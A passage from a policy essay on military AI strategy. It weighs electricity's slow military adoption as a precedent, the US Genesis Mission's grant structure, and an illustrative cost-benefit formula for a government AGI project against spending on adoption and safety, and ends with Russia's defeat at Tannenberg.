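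Armies and navies also adopted electricity piecemeal. French troops used searchlights during the Prussian siege of Paris in 1870, and the American government bought 1,300 telephones for its forces in 1905. By 1914 about half of the British battle fleet could aim and fire its guns from one central position. Radio let commanders direct distant ships, though the enemy could listen in. Hardly any of these uses would have justified a national crash programme, but together they transformed warfare. Electricity also made factories more productive, so countries could build more weapons of every kind.

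Ding and Dafoe expect AI to follow a similar course. They date the present wave of AI to the early 2010s, and if it follows electricity's timetable, its largest military effects might not arrive until about the 2050s. They doubt that anybody can predict those effects. People first used steam engines only to pump water from mines, and in the late 1940s an American government survey estimated that about 100 large computers would meet the whole country's needs.

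If the most important military uses of AI are hard to predict, a single large project is a poor way to buy military power, because officials would have to choose the use in advance. Governments would do better to pay for many modest military uses and help industry adopt existing models. Training many competent engineers to adapt those models to ordinary jobs would matter more than having a few star researchers.

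Other scholars expect AI to help countries that are behind. Ding and Dafoe quote Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, who thought that commercial AI might spread quickly to the world's armed forces and narrow the gap between them. They reply that an army can acquire a technology without adopting it widely, as it would if it bought a single dynamo. This is persuasive about armies, but their theory rests mainly on one technology, electricity, and they admit that a single case is limited evidence. AI also differs from electricity because it can act on its own.

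### Whether AGI would shorten the delay

AGI might remove the cause of the delay. Electrification was slow largely because people had to learn new skills and redesign factories, ships and training. An AI able to do most intellectual work could supply the missing engineers and do much of the redesign itself. Ding and Dafoe partly allow for this in a footnote citing evidence that each new general-purpose technology has taken less time than the last to raise productivity. They wrote in 2021, and AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected, so the 2050s now seem a late estimate for the first large military effects.

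Some of the delay would remain, because it has causes other than a shortage of intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) judges that using autonomous drones to full effect would mean redesigning military doctrine, force structure, training and supply. It expects software-only AI to be simpler to build and expand, but still to meet technical limits and institutional inertia. An AI could write a new training manual in minutes, but soldiers would still have to practise the new methods, and generals would have to agree to give up units they command.

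A shorter delay would favour the single large project only if its owner could also keep others from using AGI for long enough to matter. If AGI arrived in 2028 and any country could use it within a year, the countries with trained staff, spare electricity and modern networks would benefit first, and money spent on adoption would also pay off sooner.

### Following the historical advice

Lin wants independent experts to examine a programme early, and funding to depend on demonstrated progress. The Genesis Mission, the American programme for using AI in science, follows the second part of this advice fairly well. The Energy Department's first call for projects, which is only one part of the mission, is worth $293 million (MeriTalk, *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*, 2026). Teams can start with $500,000 to $750,000 for a nine-month trial, then apply for $6 million to $15 million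 over three years (Klein, *DOE Launches $293 Million Genesis Mission for National Science Challenges*, 2026).

The timetable weakens the arrangement because teams must apply for the larger grant before they finish the trial that should show whether they deserve it. The Energy Department announced the projects on 22 July 2026, and its application form, *The Genesis Mission* (2026), sets a deadline less than five months later, on 17 December, for teams moving from the small grants to the large ones. Officials could still wait for the final results before paying. Other teams skipped the trial. Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026) reports that the largest award gives $60 million over three years to a project led by Idaho National Laboratory, which aims to halve the time needed to develop a nuclear reactor. Some ideas may be mature enough to skip the trial, but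 this award is four times the advertised maximum.

The Pentagon's sudden request for $46 billion of AI computing is much further from Lin's advice. A more cautious request would have sought money for a few data centres and made funding for more depend on how much the armed services used them.

Independent review has not always stopped bad programmes. Bell Laboratories told the Nixon administration that Safeguard had little military value, but the army finished a site anyway. A review can stop a programme only if its findings reach someone willing and able to withhold the money. This is difficult for the Pentagon's "AI-enabled deterrence" programme because it is secret. Experts with security clearances could review it, but Congress would have to insist that they not work for the office requesting the money.

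Lin also wants the people who will use the equipment to experiment more. He points to the gun trucks of the Vietnam War, which soldiers armoured with scrap metal to protect convoys from ambush, and to a network of small innovation teams at more than eighty American air and space force bases. Nobody publishes total spending on such work, but Lin thinks it gets less than 1 per cent of the $384.3 billion that the Pentagon has for buying and developing equipment in 2026, or under $4 billion. The war in Ukraine gives the idea some support. The Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* contends that shortages forced Russia to make choices about military AI that worked better than those of the richer West.

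Local experiments suit AI better than they suit warships, because a military unit can adapt a model cheaply and drop it if it fails. But a unit cannot train a leading model or build a data centre, and Lin recommends local experiments only for fairly cheap systems. Hundreds of separate experiments could also leave the armed services with incompatible software, so somebody must set common standards.

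Belfield advises making sure a rival is racing before joining the race. He suggests watching whether leading researchers stop publishing, who is buying and using large amounts of computing power, and what governments are spending. Public statements are not enough. In 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons, and it did so, but Soviet leaders assumed the Americans would cheat. Partly for that reason, the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

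American policy does not follow Belfield's advice consistently. On its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the government announces, "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." Its reason, as in the AI Action Plan, is that whoever has the largest ecosystem will set global standards. But Aschenbrenner uses "superintelligence" to mean a war-winning machine, and the evidence that China is racing to build one is much weaker than the evidence of a commercial race. Officials who use one slogan for both races may come to treat evidence of the commercial race as proof of the military one.

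Kuo warns against stripping proven forces to pay for new ones. In June, the Pentagon nonetheless considered whether to sacrifice conventional weapons for cheap autonomous ones. Haelig and Sheers had already complained in *Stuck in the Cul-de-Sac* (2025) that American defence spending puts innovation ahead of deterrence. The Senate's draft budget is closer to Kuo's position, since it gives munitions more than seven times as much as drones and counter-drone defences.

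The evidence from Ukraine supports trading some artillery for drones in certain kinds of war. Defense.info's *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* discusses the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon's view that drones have transformed close combat there, largely replacing artillery along a static front of about 600 miles. O'Hanlon sees limits to how far they can replace forces that move and seize ground. An army that expects a static war might reasonably buy fewer guns and more drones, but one that expects to cross an ocean first should be slower to copy Ukraine. Kuo also accepts that a service can invest too little in a new capability, but he warns that officers should see it work against a capable opponent before they give up what it replaces.

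### A worked decision

Suppose the American government is deciding whether to spend $120 billion in a year on a project to build AGI, or to spend the same money on adopting AI, protecting networks and researching safety. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) proposed the Manhattan Project's peak share of the economy as a yardstick for an AGI project. That share was equivalent to about $80 billion at the time and is about $120 billion now.

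Money speeds up a project only once researchers know how to divide the problem into parts. Levin and Maas point out that the United States could have spent 40 per cent of its income on nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not had a bomb by 1935. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency began spending about $100 million a year on what would now be called AGI. Levin and Maas think the agency badly misjudged how close the goal was.

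In 2020 they doubted that the field was ready for a sprint, partly because no AI laboratory had attracted even several billion dollars a year. They reasoned that if anyone had a convincing plan, rich technology companies would be funding it. Those companies and other investors now spend far more than several billion dollars a year, which suggests that many of them think money can buy AGI. But their spending also reduces what a government can add. The $120 billion is less than half of what private investors put into American AI companies in 2025.

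The funding rule therefore needs some changes. Let p be the extra chance of success that public money brings, beyond what companies would achieve alone, and V the value of that success. As before, r is how much the project lowers the chance that a rival gets there first, and D is the harm if it does. Let a be the increase in the chance of a disaster that the project causes, L the loss from such a disaster, and K the value of the computers and skills the project leaves behind. Fund the project when

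pV + K + rD − aL > C

where C is the value of the alternative. The following figures are invented and in billions of dollars. V is 2,000, K is 40, D is 5,000 and L is 10,000. C is 150, so the alternative returns somewhat more than it costs.

| Situation | pV | K | rD | −aL | Total | Fund? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: p = 3%, r = 1%, a = 0.5% | 60 | 40 | 50 | −50 | 100 | No |
| Companies run short of money: p = 10% | 200 | 40 | 50 | −50 | 240 | Yes |
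| China is racing and the project holds it off: r = 3% | 60 | 40 | 150 | −50 | 200 | Yes |
| The same, but haste makes a disaster likelier: a = 2% | 60 | 40 | 150 | −200 | 50 | No |
| The project provokes China into racing: r = −1% | 60 | 40 | −50 | −50 | 0 | No |
| The project is safer than the companies it replaces: a = −1% | 60 | 40 | 50 | 100 | 250 | Yes |

The assumptions about China (r) and accidents (a) matter most. One percentage point of r is worth $50 billion and one point of a is worth $100 billion, compared with $20 billion for a point of p. If the other assumptions keep their starting values, the project passes once r exceeds 2 per cent. No intelligence agency or laboratory can measure a rival's chances or the risk of a disaster that precisely.

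The case for racing depends less on how powerful AGI would be than on whether the project reduces the danger from a rival by more than it adds to the danger of an accident. Someone who believes in a decisive strategic advantage will object that D is far too small. Multiplying it by ten raises rD to 500, and the project passes easily. But an AI powerful enough to let China dominate the world would also be extremely dangerous if its American makers lost control of it, and multiplying L by ten as well brings the total back to 100.

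The last row of the table is the best case for a state project. If the government took over from competing companies, it could slow down when a system looked unsafe, as Aschenbrenner hoped. This works only if the companies stop competing, because a government project that ran alongside them would add another rival to the race.

The alternative's value, C, may also be less than 150. A government would struggle to spend $120 billion well in one year on adoption and network protection, and safety research could probably use only a small part of it. If the government spent the money so badly that C fell to 80, the AGI project would pass from the starting point. A smaller programme that grew over several years would avoid much of this waste. But C should rise if AI is very dangerous, because better safety research and stronger networks would then prevent larger losses.

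The same figures give a value for Belfield's advice. Suppose there is a one in four chance that China is racing. The project is worth $200 billion if it is, and $50 billion if it isn't, because r is then zero. The average is $87.5 billion, so a government that doesn't know whether China is racing should choose the alternative. If it could find out for certain, it would switch to the project if China were racing, and gain $50 billion by doing so. Since the chance of that is one in four, it should be willing to pay up to $12.5 billion to find out. Real intelligence is never certain, so it is worth less, but it can be worth a considerable sum even to a government that doubts there is a race.

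### The cost of spending too little

Russia's defeat at Tannenberg in August 1914 shows what can happen when a country neglects an important technology. German forces destroyed a Russian army and captured about 100,000 men. According to Ding and Dafoe, one of the two Russian armies in the campaign had only twenty-five telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Russians also lacked the equipment and skill to encrypt their radio messages properly, so the Germans could read their marching orders. Two American writers on military signals, cited in the paper, blame the defeat largely on the almost complete lack of signal communications. Poor supplies and poor coordination between generals also contributed, though better signals would have improved coordination.

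The Russian army trained scientists, paid for electrical research and bought more electrical equipment than anybody else in the country. It had some of the best electric mines in the world, and in 1904 its forces were the first to jam an enemy's radio signals in combat. But Russia as a whole had few electrical engineers and no leading electrical company, and it took until 1930 to produce as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910.

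Ding and Dafoe use submarines to test whether Russia was behind in everything. Russia entered the war with 18 modern submarines, the best of which matched foreign ones, because a submarine fleet needed only a small group of specialists. The comparison is imperfect because the submarines depended on German engines, which Russia could no longer buy once the war began. Still, the gap between Russia and Britain was much smaller in submarines than in military electronics.

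Tannenberg is therefore a strong argument against neglecting AI, but it gives little support for a single large project. The Russian army already had impressive projects, but it needed thousands of ordinary technicians and a domestic industry, which take many years to develop. When the war cut off imports, Russian factories could not make the high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments they had been buying abroad, even with government help. The United States has a similar weakness in drones. The Carnegie Endowment warns that mass-producing autonomous drones would require replacing Chinese components, and that no substitutes exist yet.
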